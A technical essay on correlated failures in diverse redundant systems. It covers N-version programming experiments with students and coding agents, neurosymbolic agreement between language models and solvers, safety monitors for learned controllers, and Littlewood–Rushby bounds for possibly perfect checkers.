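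Even reliable programs can fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. Almost 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. A majority vote among five such programs would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude if they failed independently, but in the model it cuts the rate by only about two orders of magnitude. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs in the model, compared with five if failures were independent.

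Voting doesn't reduce the chance of failure on a demand where half of all programs fail, and increases it where more than half do. If 60% of programs fail on a demand, a voting triple fails on it 65% of the time, and adding more programs brings this closer to 100%. In the worked example, where the hard demands have a difficulty of exactly 0.5, a voting triple fails on 0.50% of all demands, barely less than the single program's 0.51%. A pair in which either program can stop the process fails on only 0.25%.

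These results are averages over all the programs that teams might have written, and two particular programs may never fail on the same input. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that the model can't be used to calculate how often a real pair will fail together, because estimating the difficulty of even one demand would require many separately written programs. Given the model, engineers can't assume that two programs fail independently, and they still have to measure the pair they have.

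### Two methods instead of one

If the trouble is that all the teams find the same demands hard, a project manager can try to make them find different ones hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to work by different methods, such as different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty for each demand, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes:

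chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the worked example, suppose each method still finds 1% of demands hard, but not necessarily the same 1%. The result depends on how far the two slices overlap:

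| Share of each method's hard demands that the other also finds hard | Both fail, per million demands | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,500 | 96 times as often |
| Half | 1,251 | 48 times as often |
| A tenth | 251 | 10 times as often |
| A hundredth | 26 | The same |
| None | 1 | 26 times less often |

The last row is a great improvement, but the two programs do better than independent ones only if their slices overlap by less than 1%, which is less than two slices chosen at random would. Anything that makes a demand difficult for people in general increases the overlap. Littlewood accepts that negative correlation may be very rare in practice.

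Some pairs of individual faults never cause a joint failure, though. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a reactor protection system, and researchers later switched the faults in early versions on and off in pairs. In one pair that never caused a joint failure, the faulty function in one program erred only by returning 1 instead of 0, and the matching function in the other program erred only by returning 0 instead of 1, so both could not be wrong at the same time.

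Mixing methods is usually sensible even without a negative covariance. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, θ_A × θ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². On average, a mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the mean of the rates for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs. Littlewood recommends using one of each when an engineer has no reason to prefer either method. If A's programs are known to be much more reliable, two of those may still be better. The hospital's learned model and its rules program are two such methods, and using both helps only to the extent that they are likely to fail on different patients.

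### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

John Knight and Nancy Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986, describes their experiment, in which students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. Each program read a set of radar points, worked out whether each of fifteen mostly geometric conditions held, and combined the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Counting intermediate results, it produced 241 yes/no outputs.

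Twenty-seven programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Each program got different cases, so that the test would not filter the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more random cases and compared their outputs with a "gold" program's, which an earlier project had tested on several million cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases.

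Knight and Leveson used each program's measured failure rate to calculate how often two or more programs should fail on the same case if their failures were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post from 2026, gives the expected count as 127 cases. The actual count was 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

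One of the Virginia programs failed 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs also failed all 323. If the programs failed independently, their failure rates would predict less than one case in common. Contact between classmates doesn't explain the overlap, because the two programs were written on opposite sides of the country.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons to limited precision, and in borderline cases the answers differed. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry,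 not to the specification, which an earlier project had used and they had corrected. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) concluded that minor changes to the development environment would have done little to prevent the faults behind the joint failures.

Programs that share a mistake can still fail on different inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but only eight cases made more than one of them fail. Programs also failed on the same inputs because of unrelated faults, sometimes in completely different parts of the code.

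Bishop explains one way that unrelated faults can make programs fail on the same inputs. Suppose a program gives a warning if any one of several conditions is true. If it gets one condition wrong, the mistake shows only when all the others are false, because otherwise the warning is on anyway. Say the others are all false on one demand in 50, and two programs have unrelated faults that each independently get a condition wrong on 1% of demands. Each program then fails on 0.02% of demands, and both fail together on two in a million. Multiplying their failure rates gives 0.04 in a million, which is fifty times too low. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the demands on which the other conditions are false are the hard ones, although nobody would find them hard to program. The launch problem has many conditions joined in this way, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case for this kind of dependence.

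### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students criticized the experiment over the following years. They said the programs were classroom exercises, too small and too lightly tested, and that a disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiments at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare. In one, six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

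In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed far less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They found no evidence that the six-language study had tested independence. It had counted identical faults, whereas a voting system depends on whether the programs fail at the same time. They added that its 64-page specification had prescribed algorithms in such detail that the programs could hardly differ in ways that mattered. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since run the same kind of test on twenty programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

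A stronger objection came from Mark Joseph, one of the former students, who argued that a joint failure produces a wrong result only if the programs' wrong answers match. He was right as far as anyone who uses disagreement as a warning is concerned. Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system is meant to keep the service running, which it cannot do without a correct majority. They also repeated the votes separately for each output, as the critics had suggested, and got the same results.

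*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) gave the critics better evidence. It reported on 34 programs, written by student teams in Hong Kong, that estimated an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might be faulty. NASA had used the same problem for its twenty programs 17 years earlier. After an acceptance test of about 1,200 cases, six times as many as Knight and Leveson had used, 30 of the 34 programs ran another 100,000 random cases without failing. Among the other four, two programs failed together on 57 cases. Multiplying their failure rates gives an expected 62 such cases, so as a group they failed together about as often as independence predicts.

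The pairs behind that total differed, though. One pair failed together 25 times, when 8 would be expected if they failed independently, and another never failed together, when 17 would be expected. Only four programs failed, which is also too few to settle much. The study does suggest that thorough testing can remove many shared faults, since these were common before acceptance. Thirteen of the 34 programs had the same display-mode fault. Four did not trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, a fault also found in eleven of the twenty NASA programs. The display was one of the simplest parts of the job, and Cai and colleagues think programmers neglected it for that reason. "Difficulty" in Eckhardt and Lee's sense means only that many programs go wrong, which can happen on an easy task if many teams are careless about it.

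Knight and Leveson concluded that the reliability of N-version programming might be lower than calculations based on independence suggest. They limited this conclusion to the program they studied, and they did not say that N-version programming was useless. Their critics produced nothing that overturns the conclusion. How much lower the reliability is depends on the problem and on how thoroughly the programs have been tested.

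### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

In the original experiment, 27 programmers wrote one program each. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026) using coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting code. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program from the 1986 specification. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

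Forty-eight of the programs passed a 200-case acceptance test. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed immediately, and only four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 on a million random cases. Twenty-seven never failed, but two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

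That is 3.7 times the prediction, compared with ten times in 1986, but the agents' programs were more alike than the students'. One very poor program, which failed 10,469 cases, lowers the ratio by inflating the prediction for the whole group. Among the 17 Rust programs, which do not include it, five joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, and there were 419.

Most of the failures involved two conditions about circles. One of them is whether three points are too far apart to fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many of the programs instead calculated the *circumcircle*, the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but they lie almost in a line, so their circumcircle has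 a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points do not fit.

This mistake appeared in all three languages and with several of the agent tools. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases. Sixteen of those failed on nothing else, so their failure records were identical regardless of tool, model or language. Two further programs shared ten other cases, bringing the total to 429.

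Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is fair for a smaller group of failures, in which programs measured an angle from the other side and, like the students who used cosines, got a different answer in borderline cases because of limited precision. It is less convincing for the circle failures, because the specification called for testing whether the points fit inside a circle and the programs tested something else. Learned habits are a more likely cause, since the models' training data overlaps heavily and probably includes the circumcircle formula often.

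If two of these programs were chosen at random, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that both came from the eighteen. Both would be wrong on the 419 cases, and since each condition is either true or false, they would almost certainly be wrong in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the errors.

### What voting gained

A second or third program can still be useful even if the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. In the table below, a triple fails a case if at least two of its three programs fail it. The figures for triples in the 1986 column, and for triples under independence in both columns, follow from the published counts.

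| Per million cases | 27 student programs, 1986 | 48 agent programs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures, single program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures, voting triple | 37 | 131 |
| Average failures, voting triple, if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Voting reduced failures in both experiments, but by far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. It reduced the students' failures by a factor of 19 and the agents' by a factor of three. The agents wrote better programs than the students, but their triples failed more than three times as often. The exact ratio means little because the two sets of test cases were not identical, but there is a clear reason for the difference, which is that the agents' programs failed on the same cases more often. In 1986, no case caused more than eight of the 27 student programs to fail, and only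 two cases caused that many to fail. In 2026, 419 cases each caused 18 of the 48 agent programs to fail.

Gains also vary widely in other experiments. Bishop reports that the average triple of NASA's twenty programs failed only four times less often than a single program, although the rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of 30. Bishop gives a factor of about 13 for a later set of flight-control programs. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some triples from the 1986 programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

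Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy. They cite the fall in average failures from 387 to 131 when programs vote in triples, and the 11,844 triples, 68% of the total, that never failed. But most of the fall comes from one program. The worst of the 48 programs failed 10,050 cases in addition to the shared 419, which accounts for 209 of the 387 average failures. No other program failed on those 10,050 cases, so every triple outvoted it.

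Voting was much less effective against the most important mistake, which made 18 of the 48 single programs (37.5%) fail on the same 419 cases. A triple fails on these cases if it contains at least two of those 18 programs, and 5,406 of the 17,296 possible triples (31%) do. Voting removed none of the 419 failures for those triples, so the worst triples still failed 419 times, and the average for all triples is 131, which is 31% of 419.

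Twenty-seven of the single programs never failed, so choosing one at random gave a 56% chance of getting a program that never failed. Choosing three at random and having them vote raised the chance of never failing to 68%, but required building and running three programs. The same effort might do more if put into testing. The 200-case acceptance test had only an 8% chance of exposing a fault that shows up 419 times in a million, but about 7,200 cases would have raised that chance to 95%. Such testing requires a trusted source of correct answers, which Ron and colleagues had and many projects lack. Without one, comparing the programs' outputs would at least have shown that they disagreed.

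Voting is still more useful than these averages suggest. An engineer who commissions a single program may get the one that failed 10,469 times, whereas the worst triple failed 419 times. Littlewood and colleagues similarly describe diversity as insurance against an unusually unreliable program. The agents' results support voting when nobody can tell the good programs from the bad, but they don't support mixing tools for the sake of variety. All eleven of the admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex were among the 27 that never failed, so any three of them would have formed a triple that never failed. Replacing two of the three with programs from other tools could have produced a triple that failed 419 times.

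## How learned and symbolic subsystems fail differently

The coding agents' programs probably failed together because the models behind them had learned the same tendencies. A rule-based program does not learn from examples, so engineers have a better reason to hope that it and a learned model will fail on different demands.

### Examples and rules

A learned subsystem is weakest where its examples were few or misleading. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Both require the same action, so a model can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still make the right decision every time in training. The mistake matters only if engineers reuse what it learned in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people.

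Language models can also make reasoning errors in fluent prose. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from GPT-4, a leading model at the time. In one, GPT-4 wrote that the premises gave no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then labelled the statement false when the right answer was "uncertain". In another, it was given the premises that students with an F1 visa must apply for permission to work and that Mike must apply, and it wrongly concluded that Mike has an F1 visa. It also made more mistakes as the chain of reasoning grew longer.

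*LINC* also tests an alternative of the same name. The model only translates the premises into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and a theorem prover works out what follows. The prover doesn't commit Mike's fallacy, but it fails in other ways. Given that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*, it could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula stated that Harry was a person. In another case, the translation turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover could not infer that the man was German.

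A symbolic subsystem that lacks a rule can perform badly on a whole class of problems. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026), a solver that handled only statements about order solved 16.7% of 60 puzzles, while one with a fuller set of constraints solved all 60. *MathCoPilot* (2026) reports that three models failed every attempt at formal proofs about integrals, and attributes such complete failures partly to missing formal groundwork.

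Rules can also work as their writers intended and still give a bad result. If a drug helped every patient, then logically it helped some patients, but most people who read "some" will assume that it failed the others. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that logic-based fact-checkers will pass misleading claims of this kind. They suggest having a language model check the logic's output, because language models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

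Some symbolic failures are easy to notice. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates formal programs that will not run from those that run but encode the problem wrongly. A program that will not run produces no answer, so only the second kind can produce a false agreement.

### Opposite weaknesses

These differences could even make the errors negatively correlated. People tend to write rules for rare, dangerous cases, where a model has few training examples, and struggle to write them for common but untidy cases, where it has many.

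Suppose the hospital's next 1,000 patients fall into three groups, and that within each group the two subsystems fail independently.

| Patients | Number | Model fails | Rules program fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 1% | 1% |
| Rare condition, covered by a rule | 100 | 40% | 1% |
| Common complication, no rule | 100 | 1% | 40% |

Each subsystem fails on 4.9% of patients overall. If their failures were independent across all patients, both would fail on 2.4 patients in 1,000. In this example both fail on only 0.9 in 1,000, because the patients who are hard for one are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller's model allows for this negative covariance.

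Now suppose that 20 of the ordinary patients have a condition that is both rare and missing from the rules, and that each subsystem fails on half of them. The expected number of joint failures rises from 0.9 to 5.9, when independence would predict 3.5. These 20 patients are only 2% of the total, but they raise the ratio of expected joint failures to the number predicted by independence from just over a third to 1.7. The hospital would struggle to identify them by studying how the two subsystems work, because the rule writers did not anticipate their condition and the training data did not adequately cover it.

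Experiments show that the benefits of adding symbolic reasoning vary from task to task. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, compared ordinary neural networks with networks that passed their outputs to a logic program. The combined models did better on some measures of reliability, mainly where the task involved known arithmetic operations and large inputs, but "not across the board". Combined models that had learned shortcuts were easier to attack, even when they were just as accurate.

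### When a model's answer matches a solver's

Olausson and colleagues gave GPT-4 182 logic questions from the FOLIO set, each with the answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". The model answered each question directly, reasoning in words, and also translated it for the prover. The direct route was right 75% of the time and the prover route 73%. The direct answer alone was wrong on 24 questions, the prover's alone was wrong on 29, and both were wrong on 21.

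The two routes shared 21 errors where independence would predict about 12, so the error correlation is 0.25. That is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models, which is disappointing for two such different methods. But Olausson and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 questions were ambiguous or wrongly specified. Without those, there are five joint errors where independence would predict six. This comparison makes the routes look a little more independent than they are, because Olausson and colleagues examined only the questions that both routes got wrong. Still, most of the correlation seems to have come from the questions themselves, a kind of common cause discussed in "Shared inputs and shared specifications".

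The published overlap scores imply that the two routes gave the same wrong answer on between 10 and 16 questions. They therefore agreed on about two-thirds of the questions, and their shared answer was right 87–92% of the time. It would have been right 94% of the time if their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers. On the remaining third, the direct answer was right 45–50% of the time and the prover's answer 38–41%. Neither was reliable enough to choose over the other, so disagreement was a good reason to refer the question to a person.

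Agreement between the two routes is less convincing when the answer is "uncertain" than when it is "true" or "false". When the prover returned "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the direct answer. But it returned "uncertain" for 57% of questions, often because the translation had lost a fact that the proof needed. A model that doesn't finish a long chain of reasoning also tends to answer "uncertain", so two unrelated failures can produce the same wrong answer.

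Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, made a similar comparison with five newer models and four sets of questions. Each model answered directly and also wrote a program for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. Neither route was always better. Using the solver raised the accuracy of Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite from 41% to 75% on ProofWriter, where the text states every premise, but lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini from 94.5% to 50% on FOLIO.

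Their most useful result for judging agreement comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. o3-mini's direct and solver answers agreed every time, and about a fifth were wrong. The questions don't supply the facts needed to answer them, so the model has to write those facts into the program. If it writes in a false claim, the solver will correctly derive the same answer that the model would have given directly.

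The results for another model, DeepSeek R1, support the same conclusion. Its direct answers to StrategyQA were 85.8% right and its solver answers 77.6%. On yes/no questions, that gap means the two must disagree at least 8% of the time. In a sample of about 100 questions, they disagreed about 7% of the time, roughly the minimum. The sample is small, but it suggests that the solver answers were wrong on nearly all the questions the direct answers got wrong, and on some others as well.

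A solver can also be so biased towards one answer that its agreement provides no support. On FOLIO, the programs written by Gemini Flash 2.0 returned "true" for 63 of 70 true statements and for all 42 false ones. Because this solver was slightly more likely to return "true" when the statement was false, its agreement should slightly lower confidence in a direct answer of "true".

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement differently. Its system has one model translate each question twice, runs a solver on both translations, and answers only if the two agree. On a set of medical calculations, the two agreed on 78% of questions with a model called Seed, and 92.9% of those answers were right. With a DeepSeek model, they agreed on 66.6%, and 95.2% of those answers were right.

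For the remaining questions, Li and colleagues used the same model's direct answer, which it gave with access to reference material. The published rates imply that these answers were right about 80% of the time for both models. Seed's direct answers were right on 76% of all the questions, so it did no worse where its translations had conflicted. DeepSeek did somewhat worse on those questions, at about 80% compared with 88% on the others. So even within a single model, the questions that were hard to translate were not always hard to answer directly.

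| What the system compares | Cases where they agree | Right when they agree | Right on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's direct answer and a prover's, logic questions (Olausson and colleagues) | 65–68% | 87–92% | Direct 45–50%, prover 38–41% |
| o3-mini's direct answer and a solver's, general knowledge (Ganguly and colleagues) | 100% | About 80% | No such cases |
| Two translations by Seed, medical calculations (Li and colleagues) | 78% | 93% | Direct 80% |
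| Two translations by DeepSeek, medical calculations (Li and colleagues) | 67% | 95% | Direct 81% |

The last two rows measure agreement between two solver answers from the same model, so a wrong answer can still pass if the model misreads the text the same way both times. On questions about contracts, 252 of DeepSeek's wrong answers passed the agreement test. Rechecking the extracted facts against the source text removed 63 of them, along with 51 right answers.

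All these comparisons assume that the solver produced the second answer. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) lists three ways models misuse solvers. They answer without calling the solver, give it the wrong problem, or ignore its result when it contradicts their own prediction. In the first and last cases, the second answer comes from the model, not the solver.

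### Which one to believe

When two subsystems disagree, which answer to trust depends on the pair. In *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a model writes its reasoning as a program whose steps a type checker can verify. Under the looser of two acceptance rules, this method solved 104 questions that the model's plain answers got wrong, while the plain answers solved only four that the method missed. The plain answers are therefore nearly useless as a check on the program. With GPT-4 and the prover, by contrast, each corrected the other about equally often.

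How far to trust each subsystem can also depend on which answer it gives. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five recent models on four sets of logic questions. Each model wrote a step-by-step proof and gave a verdict, and a prover checked every step separately. When the correct answer was "true" or "false" and a model got it wrong, its verdict was nearly always "uncertain". The models tended to take sound steps but stop too soon.

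Canoğlu and Qara therefore let the prover take over only when the model's verdict was "uncertain". The prover corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. When they also let it overrule definite verdicts, it changed only 10 to 15 of 2,500 answers and made the results slightly worse. When the prover took over, most of its mistakes came from self-contradictory translations, since a prover can derive anything from a contradiction.

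The step-by-step checks also gave some indication of whether the model's own verdict was right:

| Questions | All verdicts | Every step passed | Only some steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 82.4% | 87.4% | 78.5% |
| ProofWriter | 87.4% | 91.3% | 65.5% |
| ProverQA | 65.0% | 65.3% | 57.1% |

On ProverQA, the hardest set, passing every check raised confidence by 0.3 percentage points. The models answered "uncertain" on almost half of the questions that had a definite answer, and a prover that checks the steps in a proof cannot detect that the proof stops too early.

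### A neural network and the table it replaced

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how engineers can use a learned and an explicit subsystem together without assuming that they fail independently. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to select one of five instructions: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the instruction in precomputed tables that take up gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. A set of neural networks trained to imitate the tables needs only a few megabytes but doesn't match them for every input.

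*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid that keeps parts of the tables as a safety net. The engineers divide the possible encounters into small regions and try to prove mathematically that the network's instructions are consistent with the table's throughout each region. In flight, the network gives the instruction in regions where the proof succeeds, and the system keeps and uses the table for the rest.

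The comparison therefore happens before flight, and the onboard computer only has to determine which region the encounter falls in. A proof also covers every point in a region, whereas a test compares the two only at the points chosen for testing. If a proof fails only because the verification method is too crude, the only consequence is some extra memory use. The design saves more memory as the proofs cover more regions.

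This kind of agreement shows that the network is a faithful copy of the table but gives no new evidence that the table is right. If the table recommends a bad turn in some region, a network proven to match it there may recommend the same turn. The safety of the hybrid depends on the earlier work that went into the tables.

Most learned controllers have no complete table to fall back on. In the Simplex design that Zheng and colleagues recommend, a runtime monitor does the checking instead. The monitor relies on a description of the surroundings that usually comes from learned perception, so Zheng and colleagues want that description to include its uncertainty and mark unclear observations as unknown. A monitor that receives "no pedestrian" as a plain fact has no basis for intervening.

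### What a better network leaves behind

Improving a learned subsystem can reduce the benefit of monitoring it. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that could trigger emergency action. They found that further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the controller safer by itself.

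Suppose, for example, that a controller makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres. Ninety are obvious, and the monitor catches 99% of them. The other ten are subtle, and it catches 20% of them. Overall, the monitor catches 91% of the errors and misses about nine.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share the monitor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 91% | 8.9 |
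| After training | 9 | 10 | 57% | 8.1 |
| After training that adds two subtle errors | 9 | 12 | 54% | 9.7 |

In the second row, the controller makes less than a fifth as many errors as before, but the car is only 9% safer. An engineer who assumed the monitor still caught 91% of errors would expect 1.7 to get through, but the true figure is 8.1. In the third row, the controller is still much better than it was at the start, but the car is more dangerous. The monitor has not changed in either case, but training removed the errors it was good at catching.

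Training could just as well remove the subtle errors first. The risk is greatest if developers find the controller's mistakes by looking at what the monitor caught, because those are the mistakes they will fix.

*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) shows a similar pattern, although in solving problems rather than monitoring. Its system tries to prove properties of computer programs, first with symbolic methods and then with a language model. On 323 hard problems, one symbolic stage solved 75 whichever model came after it. That stage raised the total solved by a net 36 for the weakest of four models, by 22 and 15 for the next two, and by none for the strongest, which found the same facts by itself. With the strongest model, the whole system solved 314 problems, and both the model and the symbolic stage failed on the other nine.

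A monitor's catch rate therefore applies only to the network that engineers measured it with, so they need to measure it again after each round of training. This becomes harder as the network improves, because engineers can measure the catch rate only from the network's errors. In the example, the retrained controller would have to drive about five times as far as the old one to make as many errors.

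## A checker simple enough to be perfect

Training can leave only the errors that a monitor is bad at catching. This cannot happen with a faultless monitor, because it catches every error of the kind it checks for, however training changes the mix of errors. Nobody can be certain that a program has no faults, but if it is small enough to analyse thoroughly, engineers can argue that it probably has none.

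The idea came out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of two systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it has no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so it is at least plausible that its design has no faults. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how strong a safety claim engineers can make for such a pair. They call the complex subsystem A and the simple one B.

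### Never failing and seldom failing

Littlewood and Rushby call a subsystem *perfect* if it will never fail. It is *possibly perfect* if it is simple enough, and engineers have analysed it enough, for it to have a real chance of never failing.

Reliability is measured by the share of demands on which a subsystem fails. A program is perfect if it would not fail on any demand, and its *probability of imperfection* is the chance that it would fail on at least one. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, one can imagine all the programs that teams might write for the job using the same process. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that have a fault.

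A subsystem that fails on one demand in 1,000 is reliable by most standards, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once over 1,000 demands. A subsystem with a 1% probability of imperfection has at least a 99% chance of never failing, whether it faces 1,000 demands or a million.

Evidence for perfection includes a formal specification that engineers have good reason to trust, a proof that the program meets it, and failure-free tests. A single failure disproves perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole subsystem. They consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing them.

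### Multiplying without independence

Suppose either subsystem, A or B, can make the system safe on its own. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is imperfect.

1. The system fails only if both subsystems fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail on the demands that defeat A. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it always would. The chance that the system fails is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
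3. B is either perfect or imperfect, and this does not change from one demand to the next. If *p*_A is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

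The third step concerns B's imperfection, which is no evidence that a particular demand is hard. The step would be wrong if it concerned B's failures, because when B fails on a demand, the demand is probably hard, so A is more likely to fail too. The bound therefore does not require A and B to fail independently, and the second step even assumes that their failures overlap as much as possible.

The same two numbers justify much less confidence if both are failure rates. Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B on one in 100. If B also fails on every demand where A fails, the system fails on one demand in 1,000, the same rate as A alone.

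The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average of two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that the system may fail as often as A does. The chance of the system failing at least once over 10,000 demands is therefore at most 1%. A system known to have a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in that many demands.

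The bound also helps the pharmacist who has two matching doses. If the two subsystems have the numbers above and a possibly perfect rules program accepts nearly all correct doses, at most about one accepted dose in 100,000 is wrong.

### Two beliefs that move together

In practice, nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly. A safety assessor has beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that A's developers misunderstood the requirements, and that B's developers may have too.

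Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the requirements were clear or confusing. If they were clear, A fails on 2 demands in 10,000 and B has a 0.2% chance of being imperfect. If they were confusing, the figures are 18 in 10,000 and 1.8%. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1%, but the average of the products is 1.64 in 100,000, 64% more than the product of the averages. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect when demands vary in difficulty, but here the variation is in what the assessor believes.

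Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a term, *C*, for the probability of a common cause that makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B

*P*_A and *P*_B are the assessor's average estimates, assuming no such common cause. Littlewood and Rushby think that a *C* of 1 in 10 million could be defensible for common causes alone. They suggest using 1 in 100,000 so that *C* also covers any link between the beliefs about A and B. This is the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults. Multiplying 1 in 1,000 for A by 1 in 100 for B and adding *C* gives about 2 in 100,000.

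Half of that total is *C*, and improving A or B does not reduce it. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, repeats the calculation with a B that is ten times less likely to be imperfect, and the total falls only to 1.1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that common causes are the only sound reason for the beliefs to be linked. They say that if A fails more often on some kinds of demand, this should not affect confidence in B, because a machine-checked proof covers every demand equally. But Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is difficult, which would make it less likely that B's developers got everything right. Their view seems more realistic unless the proof covers everything that could go wrong in B, and it means *C*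 has to cover a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

### Bounds that ignore the link

An assessor can also avoid estimating how beliefs about A and B are linked. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) derive bounds that require only the separate beliefs and hold however they are linked.

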